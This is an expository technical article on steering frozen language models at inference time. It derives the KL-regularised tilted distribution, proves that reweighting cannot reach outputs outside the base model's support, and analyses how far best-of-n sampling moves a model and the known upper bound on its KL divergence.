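# Inference-time alignment of frozen language models, and what reweighting their outputs can and cannot do

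## What does it mean to align a language model without changing its weights?

Inference-time alignment methods steer a language model toward the answers that some group of people prefers, without changing the model's weights (the numbers set by training). The more familiar approach changes the weights. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers collect human judgements on pairs of answers, fit a scoring model to those judgements, and then train the language model further until its answers score well. Inference-time methods also score answers, but they don't train the model further. *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* (2026) describes them as selecting or steering the model's responses according to a reward signal when the model is used.

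All of these methods raise or lower the odds of outputs that the frozen model already produces. How much this can change a model's behavior is an open question, and it matters in practice, especially when the model has to serve people who want something it rarely or never produces. Stating the question precisely requires a little probability theory.

### A language model as a distribution over responses

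A language model assigns a probability to every possible response to a prompt, one token at a time. A token is a word or a fragment of a word. Given the prompt and the tokens so far, the network outputs a raw score, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by exponentiating each logit and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. With a vocabulary of three tokens and logits of 2, 1 and 0, the exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, and the probabilities are 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. A sampling program draws one token, appends it to the text and runs the network again. The probability of a complete response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*), so a response of three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9 has probability 0.18.

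Adding a number to a logit multiplies the corresponding probability by a factor, before rescaling. If the third logit in the example rises from 0 to 2, its exponential grows from 1 to 7.39, and dividing by the new sum gives probabilities of 0.422, 0.155 and 0.422. Reweighting means multiplying probabilities by non-negative factors and then rescaling them to sum to one. The methods below are all versions of it.

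The base model is the frozen model whose outputs we reweight. It is usually written π_ref, and π_ref(y | x) is the probability it assigns to response y given prompt x. "Base" here means only that the model is the starting point. It may already have gone through instruction tuning, which trains a model to answer requests.

Real models have far too many possible responses to list, so a toy case will carry the arithmetic. Suppose that a prompt has four possible replies:

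| Reply | Base probability | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 | 0 |
| B | 0.299 | 1 |
| C | 0.001 | 2 |
| D | 0 | 10 |

The support of the base model is the set of responses that have a probability above zero for a given prompt and decoding rule. Here that set is A, B and C, whose probabilities add up to 0.7 + 0.299 + 0.001 = 1. Softmax alone never yields an exact zero, because an exponential is always positive. A zero like D's typically comes from the decoding rule, for instance top-k sampling, which draws only from the k most probable tokens at each step.

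The rewards come from a reward model, which scores responses as a proxy for the preference one wants to satisfy. Developers usually build it by adding a small output layer to a language model so that it returns a single number, then fitting it to human comparisons. They typically use the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability that a rater prefers one response to another is 1/(1 + e^−d), where d is the first response's score minus the second's. B scores one point more than A, so a rater should prefer B in 1/(1 + e^−1), or about 73 per cent, of comparisons. Since the probability depends only on the difference between scores, the zero point of the scale is arbitrary.

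The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far a steered model has moved from its base. It is the average of ln[π(y)/π_ref(y)] over responses y drawn from π, where π is the steered model's distribution and π_ref is the base model's. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat. A steered model that always replied with B would have a divergence of ln(1/0.299) = 1.21 nats from the base model, and one that always replied with C would have a divergence of ln(1/0.001) = 6.91 nats. If it always replied with D, the divergence would be infinite because the base model gives D zero probability.

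### The objective and its solution

If expected reward were the only aim, the best policy (a policy is any rule that assigns probabilities to responses) would always return the response with the highest score, however strange. The usual objective therefore subtracts a penalty for moving away from the base model:

J(π) = expected reward under π − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The positive number β sets how strongly the model is penalised for moving away from its starting point. As Lambert explains, a larger β keeps the model closer to that starting point and leaves it less freedom to increase reward. There are two reasons to want the penalty. First, as Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) note in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, a small divergence suggests that the steered model has largely kept the base model's abilities. Second, the reward model is only a proxy for what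 people want, and optimising hard against it can lower true quality while the score rises.

Some papers cap the KL divergence instead of penalising it. Phan, Mackey and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation*, maximise expected reward with the divergence held to at most ε. When the cap binds, this gives the same family of solutions, although the paper's β is the inverse of the one used here.

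The objective has an exact solution, and the derivation is short. Fix one prompt and leave x out of the notation. Written as sums over responses, the objective is

J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) ln[π(y)/π_ref(y)]

Only policies that stay inside the support of the base model need attention, since any other policy incurs an infinite penalty. Both sums weight their terms by π(y), so they combine into one:

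J(π) = −β Σ π(y) { ln[π(y)/π_ref(y)] − r(y)/β }

Now multiply each base probability by exp(r(y)/β), call the total Z, and divide by it to obtain a proper distribution:

π_β(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z, where Z = Σ π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β)

Taking logarithms gives ln π_β(y) = ln π_ref(y) + r(y)/β − ln Z. With this substitution the expression in braces becomes ln[π(y)/π_β(y)] − ln Z, and the objective takes the form

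J(π) = β ln Z − β · KL(π ‖ π_β)

The first term does not depend on π. The second contains a KL divergence, which is never negative and equals zero only when its two distributions are the same (Gibbs' inequality). The best policy is therefore the tilted distribution π_β, and the best attainable value is β ln Z.

For the four replies at β = 1, the factors are e^0 = 1, e^1 = 2.718, e^2 = 7.389 and e^10, which is about 22,026. Multiplying each reply's base probability by its factor gives 0.7 for A, 0.8128 for B, 0.0074 for C and 0 for D, whose base probability is zero. These products sum to Z = 1.5202, and dividing by Z gives probabilities of about 0.460, 0.535, 0.005 and 0. Expected reward rises from 0.301 to 0.5444, with a KL divergence from the base model of 0.1256 nats. The objective is therefore 0.4188, which equals ln Z, as the derivation requires. The base model scores 0.301 on the same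 objective, and a policy that always returned B would score 1 − 1.21 = −0.21.

Lower values of β push the distribution further:

| Distribution | A | B | C | D | Expected reward | KL to base (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.700 | 0.299 | 0.001 | 0 | 0.301 | 0 |
| Tilt, β = 1 | 0.460 | 0.535 | 0.005 | 0 | 0.544 | 0.126 |
| Tilt, β = 0.5 | 0.236 | 0.745 | 0.018 | 0 | 0.782 | 0.478 |
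| Tilt, β = 0.1 | below 0.001 | 0.013 | 0.987 | 0 | 1.987 | 6.760 |

Reply C has twice the reward of B but is still rare at β = 1, because B starts out 299 times as probable and one extra point of reward multiplies C's relative weight by only 2.7. C becomes more probable than B once β falls below 1/ln 299, or about 0.175. In theory, then, a tilt can turn a one-in-a-thousand reply into the usual one if the penalty is low enough.

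This is harder to do on a real model, because Z is a sum over every possible response. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^470 different sequences of 100 tokens. *Guided Speculative Inference for Efficient Test-Time Alignment of LLMs* (2025) notes that exact sampling from the tilted distribution is intractable for responses longer than one token. Practical methods approximate this distribution or depart from it in ways their designers consider acceptable.

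This algebra does not depend on the weights being frozen. Beirami and colleagues list reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, direct preference optimisation (which trains on preference pairs without a separate reward model) and decoding-time control as methods that try to optimise the same objective. Fine-tuning stores an approximate solution in new weights, while inference-time methods compute an approximation afresh for each request.

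### What each method does, and what access it needs

Best-of-n draws n complete responses from the base model, scores each with the reward model and returns the highest-scoring one. It needs only samples from the base model, so anyone who can send the same prompt several times and read the replies can run it.

Reward-guided decoding steers the response during generation. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) gives a general form in which the decoder adds a weighted score for the partial response to the log-probability of each candidate next token, then samples from the softmax of the totals. The method requires the base model's token probabilities at every step, at least for the candidates it considers, and control over which token comes next.

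Logit arithmetic replaces the reward model with two small language models: an expert tuned for the desired behaviour, and an anti-expert, which is the same small model before tuning. *Tuning Language Models by Proxy* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2024) introduced a version called proxy-tuning, which adds the expert's logits to those of the large model and subtracts the anti-expert's. It requires the large model's logits for every token in the vocabulary, and all three models must share that vocabulary.

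These requirements can sometimes be relaxed. Liu and colleagues also tried their method on GPT-3.5, a closed OpenAI model, using only the five highest log-probabilities at each step. *Weak-to-Strong Search* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2024) samples several short continuations from the large model, keeps those on which a small tuned model's log-probability most exceeds that of its untuned version, and repeats until the response is complete. Because the small models score completed chunks of text, their vocabulary can differ from the large model's, and the method doesn't need the large model's probabilities. An outside developer's choice of method therefore depends heavily on what the provider's interface exposes.

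### Why keep the model frozen

The most commonly cited reason to leave the weights unchanged is that fine-tuning a large model takes a great deal of computing and engineering. Chittepu and colleagues point out that developers may have to repeat it for each application, user population and change in safety requirements. A second reason is that many capable models have private weights, so outsiders cannot tune them directly. Liu and colleagues see decoding-time methods as a way for a company to keep its weights private while customers adapt the model to their needs.

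The third reason is that people's preferences vary. Zhou and colleagues argue that training a separate large model for each person's preferences is close to impossible. With a frozen model, only the scores have to change. Chittepu and colleagues, for example, train a second model to score harm as a cost, and they steer by reward minus λ times that cost, where λ is a weight that they calibrate on a small set of prompts. Suppose that, in one deployment, the harm model gives B a cost of 1 and the other three replies a cost of 0, and that λ is 2. B's net reward falls from 1 to −1. At β = 1, its tilted probability drops from 0.535 to 0.135, and A's rises from 0.460 to 0.856. Another deployment, where B isn't considered harmful, can use the original tilt at the same time and on the same weights.

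These arguments come largely from people who are proposing such methods, which still require extra computation and training. Best-of-n with n = 16 generates sixteen responses for every request, for as long as the service runs, whereas most of the extra computation for fine-tuning happens once, during training. Even with a frozen base model, someone has to collect preference data and fit a reward model, or tune a small expert. Zhou and colleagues concede that learning a value function (a model that predicts the eventual reward of an unfinished response) from scratch can be as difficult as fine-tuning a large language model, which is why they reuse small models that others have already tuned.

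The choice between training and inference-time steering therefore depends on traffic. A single preference shared by millions of users probably justifies a training run. Steering looks most attractive for deployments with few users and particular tastes, and those users may well prefer answers more like C or D than A.

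## Why can reweighting never produce an output the base model rules out?

In the four-reply example, D has a reward of 10, far above the others, but its probability stays at zero for every value of β because zero times any finite number is zero. The other inference-time methods have the same limit, though for some of them it takes a short argument to show that they multiply the base model's probabilities.

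### The support theorem

Fix a prompt and a decoding rule, and give every response y a finite, non-negative weight w(y). Reweighting then produces the distribution

π(y) = w(y) · π_ref(y) / Z, where Z = Σ w(y) · π_ref(y)

as long as Z is finite and above zero. If π_ref(y) = 0, the numerator is zero and so is π(y). The support of the steered model therefore lies inside the support of the base model.

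Conversely, reweighting can produce any target distribution π* whose support lies inside the base model's. Setting w(y) = π*(y)/π_ref(y) on the base model's support makes the products w(y) · π_ref(y) equal the target probabilities. This weight is the density ratio, the steered probability of a response divided by its base probability. In the example, a weight of 1,000 on C and zero on A and B gives a model that always replies with C. Other weights can produce any other distribution over A, B and C, but no weights can make the model return D. A response with a large density ratio takes a lot of computation to reach, but it is impossible to reach only if its base probability is zero.

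Tilting is the plainest case, since its weight, exp(r(y)/β), is finite for any finite reward and any β above zero.

Selection among samples needs a different argument, since nothing in the procedure multiplies a probability. Suppose that a program draws n responses from the base model and returns one of them by some rule, such as the highest score, a vote or a coin toss. It can return y only if at least one draw equals y. Each draw equals y with probability π_ref(y), and the chance that at least one of n events happens is no greater than the sum of their separate chances, so

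π(y) ≤ n · π_ref(y)

The right-hand side is zero whenever π_ref(y) is zero. On the support of π_ref, the ratio π(y)/π_ref(y) is the weight that the selection rule in effect applies to y. This holds whatever the scores are, so best-of-n could not return D even with a perfect reward model.

Rejection sampling draws a response y, accepts it with probability a(y), and otherwise draws again. Let A = Σ a(y) · π_ref(y) be the probability that any one attempt succeeds. The program returns y on attempt k with probability (1 − A)^(k−1) · π_ref(y) · a(y), because the first k − 1 attempts must fail and the next must draw y and accept it. Summing over all k gives π_ref(y) · a(y)/A, which is a reweighting with w = a. Kim, Thonet and colleagues (2024), in *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models*, study the case in which a(y) is 1 for responses that satisfy a strict constraint and 0 for all others,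 which gives the base distribution conditioned on the constraint. They have to assume that at least one acceptable response has positive probability, because otherwise A would be zero and the loop would never end. This would happen in the four-reply example if the program accepted only replies with a reward above 5.

Methods that act on single tokens change the probability of each next token, so the proof goes through the chain rule. Let p(y_t | y_<t) be the base probability of the t-th token given the tokens before it. The steered probability is

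q(y_t | y_<t) = p(y_t | y_<t) · m(y_t, y_<t) / Z(y_<t)

where m is a finite, non-negative multiplier and Z(y_<t) rescales the products at that step. The multiplier can come from a prefix scorer, a model that estimates from a partial response how much reward its continuations will earn. It can also come from small tuned models. Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*, use an expert trained on desirable text and an anti-expert trained on undesirable text, and their multiplier is the ratio of the two models' probabilities for the token, raised to a power α that sets the strength of the steering. At α = 3.2, a token that the expert finds twice as likely as the anti-expert does gets a multiplier of about 9.

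The probability of a response is the product of its token probabilities, so if π_ref(y) = 0, at least one factor p(y_t | y_<t) is zero. Reweighting multiplies that factor, which leaves it at zero whatever the multiplier, so the steered model also gives y zero probability. Combining methods, such as running best-of-n on top of reward-guided decoding, doesn't change this, because each stage can only keep or shrink the set of responses that had nonzero probability in the stage before.

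### Operations that fall outside the theorem

The simplest way to get an output the base model rules out is to average its probabilities with a second model's. If the base model never replies with D and the second model always does, a mixture of 90 per cent base model and 10 per cent second model returns D a tenth of the time. The mixture adds the two models' weighted probabilities, so the total can be positive even when the base model's probability is zero.

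Averaging two models' logits is different from averaging their probabilities. Because exponentiation turns sums into products, averaging the logits gives the geometric mean of the probabilities (after rescaling), so an output with zero probability under either model still has zero probability. DExperts and proxy-tuning both add and subtract logits, so the theorem applies to them.

A system can also let another model write some of the tokens. If a small tuned model writes the opening sentence and the frozen model continues from there, the opening's probability under the base model does not affect whether it appears.

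Editing can also produce an output the base model rules out. If the base model produces A 70 per cent of the time and never produces D, a program that replaces every A with D returns D 70 per cent of the time.

A new prompt changes the base distribution, so a response with zero probability after one prompt may have a high probability after another. Further training also replaces the base distribution, so the limits of prompting and training are separate from those of reweighting. Kim and colleagues' system, GUARD, combines training with reweighting by training a second model to imitate the constrained distribution and then running rejection sampling on that model's outputs. They train the second model for speed, since a sampler must reject most outputs from a base model that rarely meets the constraint. The theorem still applies to GUARD, but the outputs it rules out are now those with zero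 probability under the trained model.

Many real systems mix reweighting with other operations. If a system reranks samples and then has a second model rewrite the winner, the theorem does not apply to the final output, even though most of the system's steps are reweighting.

### Where exact zeros come from

The theorem would matter little if base models never assigned a probability of zero, and softmax alone never does. As Wu, Xuan and colleagues note in *The Invisible Leash* (2025), every finite completion that the generation rules permit therefore has some positive probability, even a transcript in an invented language or a page of random characters. (Computer arithmetic adds a small exception: 32-bit numbers cannot represent a positive value below about 10^−45, so a program may round such a probability down to zero.)

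The zero probabilities that matter come from the generation rules. A cap on length excludes every longer response. A mask sets the logits of forbidden tokens to minus infinity, for example to enforce a required format. The most common source is truncation, which discards the less probable tokens at each step. Besides top-k sampling, developers often use top-p (nucleus) sampling, which keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p.

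Developers truncate because sampling from the full distribution tends to produce unnatural text. In *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Finlayson, Koller and colleagues (2023) give a mathematical reason why truncation helps. If a model never understates a token's log-probability by more than δ, it gives every token at least e^−δ times its true probability. The true probabilities of the tokens that can occur sum to one, so the model gives those tokens at least e^−δ in total. That leaves at most 1 − e^−δ for any token whose true probability is zero, and discarding every token at or below that threshold removes all such tokens. With δ = 0.1, the threshold is about 0.095, and a sampler that used it would also discard every legitimate token the model puts below it.

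Finlayson and colleagues acknowledge that thresholds discard good tokens along with bad ones. When a deployment has unusual users, this affects some people more than others. The "true" distribution in their argument is roughly that of the text the model learned to imitate, so a threshold can easily discard a word that is common in one community but rare on the internet.

How much truncation restricts steering depends on whether it happens before or after the reward is added. In the earlier three-token example, the logits are 2, 1 and 0. Suppose a reward model adds 2 to the third logit, and decoding uses top-k with k = 2.

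| Procedure | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, no truncation | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 |
| Reweight, no truncation | 0.422 | 0.155 | 0.422 |
| Truncate, then reweight | 0.731 | 0.269 | 0 |
| Reweight, then truncate | 0.500 | 0 | 0.500 |

Truncating first sets token 3's probability to zero, and reweighting by any reward leaves it at zero. When the reward is applied first, truncation keeps token 3 and removes token 2. This is consistent with the theorem because the reward in the last row acts on the untruncated distribution, whose support contains all three tokens.

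In DExperts, Liu and colleagues chose to truncate the base model's distribution before applying the expert and anti-expert, so that these could not reintroduce tokens from its unreliable tail. They had to truncate when they applied the method to GPT-3 Ada, because OpenAI offered the model only through an interface that returned just the 100 highest log-probabilities at each step. The method could not select any other token, but it still reduced the chance that at least one of 25 continuations was toxic, according to an automatic classifier, from 0.515 to 0.111. This is weak evidence about reaching rare outputs, because avoiding toxic language mostly means choosing among ordinary words that the base model already ranks near the top.

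In a second DExperts experiment, Liu and colleagues tried to obtain positive continuations of prompts that lead overwhelmingly to negative text. According to a sentiment classifier, GPT-2 Large produced no positive continuations in 25 samples per prompt. With steering from an expert and anti-expert as large as the base model, 36 per cent of its continuations were positive, and with the smallest pair 32 per cent, although the text became less fluent by the usual automatic measure. Multiplication cannot raise a probability of zero, so the base model must have given these positive continuations some probability. An outcome that never appears in 25 samples can have a probability of several per cent or of one in a billion.

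Truncation matters more in long responses, because excluding a single token rules out the entire sequence. Suppose a user's ideal answer is 200 tokens long and each token has a 99 per cent chance of being among those the decoding rule keeps. If these chances are independent, the probability that every token is kept is 0.99^200, or about 13 per cent. But users seldom need one exact string, and an answer's content becomes unreachable only if every possible wording is excluded. For questions with checkable answers, Wu and colleagues therefore add up the probability of all correct responses under the actual decoding settings, including temperature and truncation, and call a question accessible if the total exceeds some small positive threshold. By that standard, good answers can have positive total probability and still be inaccessible in practice, because finding one would take too many samples.

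Most exact zeros therefore depend on settings that a developer who controls the decoder can change. The developer can make the excluded tokens available again by raising k or p, or by truncating after applying the reward instead of before it, at some risk to fluency. An outside developer who sees only a provider's top few tokens doesn't have these options.

### The softmax bottleneck is a different limit

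The softmax bottleneck is another restriction on a language model's outputs, and it is easy to confuse with the support limit. The model compresses the text so far into a hidden state of d numbers, then multiplies it by an output matrix to get one logit for each token in the vocabulary. Since d is usually much smaller than the vocabulary, the logits cannot all vary independently.

*Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck* (Yang, Dai and colleagues, 2017) made this precise by arranging the log-probabilities in a table with one row for each context and one column for each token. The rank of the table is the number of independent patterns needed to build all its rows, and for a softmax model it is at most d + 1. If the log-probabilities of real language have a higher rank, the model must get the distribution wrong in at least one context, however capable the rest of the network is. Yang and colleagues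 could not prove that language has such a high rank, because its true distribution is unknown, but they argued that it is likely.

A model with three tokens and a hidden state of one number h, a size that Finlayson and colleagues also use for illustration, shows the limit. If its output matrix is 1, 0 and −1, the logits are h, 0 and −h. The ratio of the first probability to the second is then e^h, and so is the ratio of the second to the third, so the square of the middle probability must equal the product of the other two. The distribution 0.4, 0.2, 0.4 breaks this rule (0.04 against 0.16), so the model can't express it for any h. Nor can it make both outer tokens more likely than the middle one. *Softmax Bottleneck Makes Language Models Unable to Represent Multi-mode Word Distributions*, by Chang and McCallum, describes the same difficulty in real models, where one hidden state can't be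 close to several plausible next words at once if the vectors of unsuitable words lie between them.

Every distribution in this example gives all three tokens a positive probability. The bottleneck limits which next-token distributions are possible, but it doesn't rule out any token.

The softmax bottleneck also appears to be a weaker limit than its early description suggested. *Lost in Backpropagation* (Godey and Artzi, 2026) proves that, with a suitable output matrix, a hidden state of just two numbers can give the most likely next token its correct probability to any desired precision, whatever the size of the vocabulary. For example, if the tokens' vectors are spaced around a circle, a hidden state that points at one of them makes that token the most likely, and a longer hidden state raises its probability. *The Softmax Bottleneck Does Not Limit the Probabilities* (Basri and Jacobs, 2026)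 extends this to the top m tokens, showing that even a randomly initialised output matrix can produce accurate probabilities for rather large values of m, with support from experiments on random and trained matrices. Godey and Artzi think the bottleneck does more damage during training. They measure that the output layer suppresses 95 to 99 per cent of the norm of the training signal (the gradient) on its way back to the rest of the network.

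These results concern the most likely tokens. Basri and Jacobs also derive an upper limit on how many probabilities any output matrix can specify, so the model may still assign the wrong probabilities to unlikely tokens. An unusual preference is most likely to depend on the model's probabilities for these tokens. Errors there can make a wanted token rarer than it should be, and so harder to reach.

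Reweighting can produce distributions that the bottleneck prevents the model from expressing on its own. At h = 0, the toy model gives each token a probability of one third. Multiplying these by 2, 1 and 2 and rescaling gives one such distribution: 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4. Averaging the probabilities of several softmaxes also removes the rank limit, as Yang and colleagues showed, but mixing hidden states before a single softmax does not.

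### Unwanted outputs survive soft reweighting

Reweighting also cannot eliminate a response in the base model's support unless it gives that response a weight of zero. Tilting never does this, because an exponential is always positive. Suppose A is the unwanted reply in the four-reply example. At β = 0.1 its probability falls from 0.7 to about 1.4 in a million, but a service that handled a million such requests a day would still return A about once a day.

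Best-of-n leaves a similar remainder. All n draws may be the same response y, and best-of-n must then return it, so y keeps a probability of at least π_ref(y)^n. A has the lowest reward in the support, so best-of-16 returns it only when all 16 draws are A, which has probability 0.7^16, or about 0.3 per cent. The remainder depends heavily on the base model's probability for the response. If the base model gave A a probability of 0.99, best-of-16 would still return it 85 per cent of the time.

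Fine-tuning has the same weakness. Kim and colleagues point out that standard fine-tuning never pushes a softmax probability to exactly zero, so a sequence that was possible before training stays possible afterwards. Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026) study alignment methods with this property in *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*. They report that larger budgets for safety filters reduced harmful outputs but did not eliminate them. They identified harmful outputs by keywords, not by human judgement.

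A hard threshold does remove outputs, by giving them a weight of exactly zero. If the program rejects every reply with a reward below 1, A disappears, and B and C are left with probabilities of 0.997 and 0.003. The guarantee covers only responses that score below the threshold, so a harmful response that the reward model scores above it still gets through. The program also needs something to return when no sample qualifies. If it returns a fixed refusal message written by the developer, the theorem doesn't apply to that message, because it was inserted rather than sampled from the model.

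Hard removal can apply to individual tokens or to whole responses, and the two give different results. For example, suppose a model writes two-token replies in which the first token is X or Y, with equal probability, and the second is "good" or "bad". The probability of "bad" is 0.9 after X and 0.1 after Y. The developer wants to exclude every reply that contains "bad".

| Reply | Base model | Reject whole replies | Delete "bad" at each step |
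|---|---|---|---|
| X good | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Y good | 0.45 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| X bad | 0.45 | 0 | 0 |
| Y bad | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |

Both procedures satisfy the constraint every time. Rejecting whole replies preserves the base model's nine-to-one preference for "Y good" over "X good". Deleting the token loses this preference, because the program picks X half the time even though X usually leads to a forbidden word. The KL divergence from the base model is 0.69 nats for rejection and 1.20 for deletion. Rejection produces the conditioned distribution, which Kim and colleagues prove is always the closest to the base model of all distributions that satisfy the constraint.

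Rejection sampling needs two draws on average here, and many more when acceptable replies are rare. Adjusted token probabilities that produce the conditioned distribution directly would avoid the repeated draws, but Kim and colleagues show that no method can compute them efficiently for every constraint. Their result assumes P ≠ NP, the widely held conjecture that some problems have solutions that are easy to check but hard to find. The proof uses a base model that writes out a hard puzzle followed by a proposed solution, and a constraint that accepts only correct solutions. The adjusted probabilities would have to be zero for any puzzle without a solution, so computing them quickly would mean solving the puzzles quickly.

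Approximate methods can still guarantee that a constraint is met. In *Controllable Generation via Locally Constrained Resampling*, Ahmed, Chang and Van den Broeck (2024) build a simpler distribution around a response sampled from the model. They condition this distribution exactly on the constraint, draw samples from it, and resample to correct for its differences from the original model. Every output satisfies the constraint, and the samples closely follow the model's conditioned distribution. When used to ban a list of toxic expressions, the method steered the model away from toxic text better than similar approaches did. The ban only guarantees that the listed expressions are absent, so a toxic sentence that uses none of them still has a positive probability.

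## How far can best-of-n move a model's output distribution?

Best-of-n has one setting, n, which is the number of responses it draws. For a given prompt, base model and reward model, n determines the output distribution. A short formula describes this distribution and can be used to calculate how far best-of-n moves from the base model and how much reward it gains.

### The exact distribution

We can lay the replies along the interval from 0 to 1 in order of increasing reward, giving each a segment as long as its base probability. In the four-reply example, A covers 0 to 0.7, B covers 0.7 to 0.999 and C covers 0.999 to 1. D comes last, but its segment has no length because its base probability is 0. Sampling from the base model is the same as picking a point uniformly at random and returning the reply whose segment contains it. Best-of-n picks n points and returns the reply whose segment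 contains the rightmost one, since segments further right have higher reward.

The rightmost point lies at or below t only if all n points do, which has probability t^n. Let F(y) be the right-hand end of y's segment, which is the probability that a base response scores no higher than y. Let F⁻(y) be the left-hand end, the probability that a base response scores strictly lower. Then best-of-n returns y with probability

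π_n(y) = F(y)^n − F⁻(y)^n

Beirami and colleagues derive the formula this way, assuming a finite number of possible responses and no ties in reward. If several responses tie, the formula gives their combined probability, and choosing at random among the tied samples divides it in proportion to the responses' base probabilities.

At n = 10 the four replies have these probabilities:

- A: 0.7^10 = 0.028
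- B: 0.999^10 − 0.7^10 = 0.962
- C: 1 − 0.999^10 = 0.010
- D: 1^10 − 1^10 = 0

Expected reward rises from 0.301 to 0.982, and the KL divergence from the base model is 1.06 nats. Almost all the gain comes from replacing A with B. C becomes nearly ten times as likely, close to the n-fold limit derived earlier. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) also proves this limit.

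### A formula for the KL divergence

Computing the divergence this way requires the base probability and the rank of every possible response, which nobody has for a real model. There is a simpler expression if every response is so improbable that its segment shrinks to a point. The output is then, in effect, the rightmost point itself. Its density at position v is the derivative of v^n, which is n·v^(n−1), while a single uniform point has density 1 everywhere. The divergence between the two is

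KL = ∫ n·v^(n−1) · ln[n·v^(n−1)] dv = ln n + (n − 1) ∫ n·v^(n−1) · ln v dv

with both integrals running from 0 to 1. Integrating the last one by parts gives −1/n, so

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

A rough argument gives nearly the same answer. Best-of-n resembles sampling from the top 1/n of the base distribution, and restricting a distribution to a fraction 1/n of its probability produces a KL divergence of exactly ln n nats from the original. The true figure is almost one nat lower because best-of-n sometimes selects a sample from below the top 1/n. For large n, this happens about 37 per cent of the time.

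For several years researchers used this formula as the exact divergence of best-of-n. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) sampled n summaries from a supervised model, kept the one their reward model scored highest, and computed the divergence as log n − (n − 1)/n. In 2022 Jacob Hilton and Leo Gao called the formula "the exact answer" in *Measuring Goodhart's law*, an OpenAI post about the effects of optimising a proxy for the real goal. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used it in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* to compare best-of-n with reinforcement learning at equal divergence. The formula is convenient because it requires only n, not the model's probabilities.

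Hilton and Gao assume in their post that the distribution has no point masses, meaning that no single outcome has positive probability. The output distribution of a language model with a finite vocabulary and a length cap consists only of point masses, so the assumption never strictly holds. Beirami and colleagues, in work first posted in 2024, showed that this can matter a great deal.

### Why the formula is only an upper bound

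In their simplest example, a model gives one of two answers, each with probability 1/2, and the reward model prefers the second. Best-of-n returns the first answer only if all n draws produce it, which has probability 1/2^n. As n grows, the model almost always gives the second answer, and the divergence approaches ln(1/0.5) = ln 2, or 0.693 nats. The divergence can never exceed this limit, but the value given by the formula keeps growing with n.

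The proof that the formula never understates the divergence goes segment by segment. A reply whose segment runs from a to b contributes

(b^n − a^n) · ln[(b^n − a^n)/(b − a)]

to the true divergence. In its place, the formula has the integral of n·v^(n−1) · ln[n·v^(n−1)] from a to b. The fraction inside the first logarithm is the average of n·v^(n−1) over the segment. Since x ln x is a convex function, its value at an average is never more than the average of its values (Jensen's inequality), so the reply's true contribution is at most the integral. Adding up all the segments gives

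KL(π_n ‖ π_ref) ≤ ln n − (n − 1)/n

The difference comes from movement inside segments. If the rightmost point moves from 0.75 to 0.95, the formula counts the change even though the reply is still B.

*Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) proves the bound a second way, using the data processing inequality, which says that applying the same function to two random quantities cannot increase the KL divergence between them. The bound is the exact divergence between the largest of n continuous random numbers and a single one, and turning those numbers into responses cannot increase it. This proof also covers tied rewards and infinite sets of responses. Mroueh shows that the bound is exact when every response has its own reward and the rewards have a continuous, strictly increasing distribution function.

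The table compares the bound with the true divergence, in nats, for the coin and for the four replies.

| n | Bound | Coin | Four replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.636 | 0.459 | 0.450 |
| 10 | 1.403 | 0.685 | 1.056 |
| 16 | 1.835 | 0.693 | 1.191 |
| 100 | 3.615 | 0.693 | 1.436 |
| 1,000 | 5.909 | 0.693 | 4.154 |

In the last column the divergence hardly changes between n = 16 and n = 100. By n = 16 best-of-n has almost eliminated A, and C is still too rare to appear often. The divergence rises again only when n is large enough for C to appear regularly among the samples, and it eventually approaches ln 1,000 = 6.91 nats, the divergence when the reply is always C. Beirami and colleagues found the same plateau in a constructed example with five outcomes, where the best outcome had a probability of one in 10,000. The divergence stayed flat until n was close to 10,000, while the formula's value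 rose steadily.

### When the bound is accurate

The bound is accurate when best-of-n rarely draws the same response twice. Beirami and colleagues prove that, when different responses have different rewards, the gap between the bound and the true divergence is at most 2n(n − 1) times the sum of the squared base probabilities, which is the chance that two independent draws are identical. Since n draws contain n(n − 1)/2 pairs, the gap is at most four times the expected number of identical pairs.

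The gap is usually tiny for long responses. Suppose two draws that have agreed so far agree on the next token with probability 0.9. They agree on all 200 tokens of a response with probability 0.9^200, or about 7 in 10 billion, and even at n = 1,000 the gap is below 0.002 nats. A five-token answer is very different, because two draws would be identical 59 per cent of the time.

The bound becomes loose when n is large compared with 1/ε, where ε is the base model's probability of producing the highest-scoring response. The gap then grows without limit, roughly as ln(nε). Beirami and colleagues tested this with Gemma 9B IT, an instruction-tuned model from Google, on four prompts from the Alpaca dataset that they chose by hand to show the effect. For prompts with little variety in their answers, such as a request for the capital of France, the bound was already loose at around n = 20. In the main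 test, the reward was the base model's own log-likelihood, so the best response was also the most probable one, which is the worst case for the bound. Rewarding short responses gave similar results.

Ties can also make the bound loose, even if no response repeats. Suppose a reward model gives 1 to correct solutions and 0 to the rest, and the base model is right 30 per cent of the time. All correct solutions tie, so best-of-n can only exclude the wrong ones. Its divergence stays below ln(1/0.3) = 1.20 nats for every n, however many different correct solutions there are. The formula is therefore most reliable for long, open-ended responses with finely graded scores.

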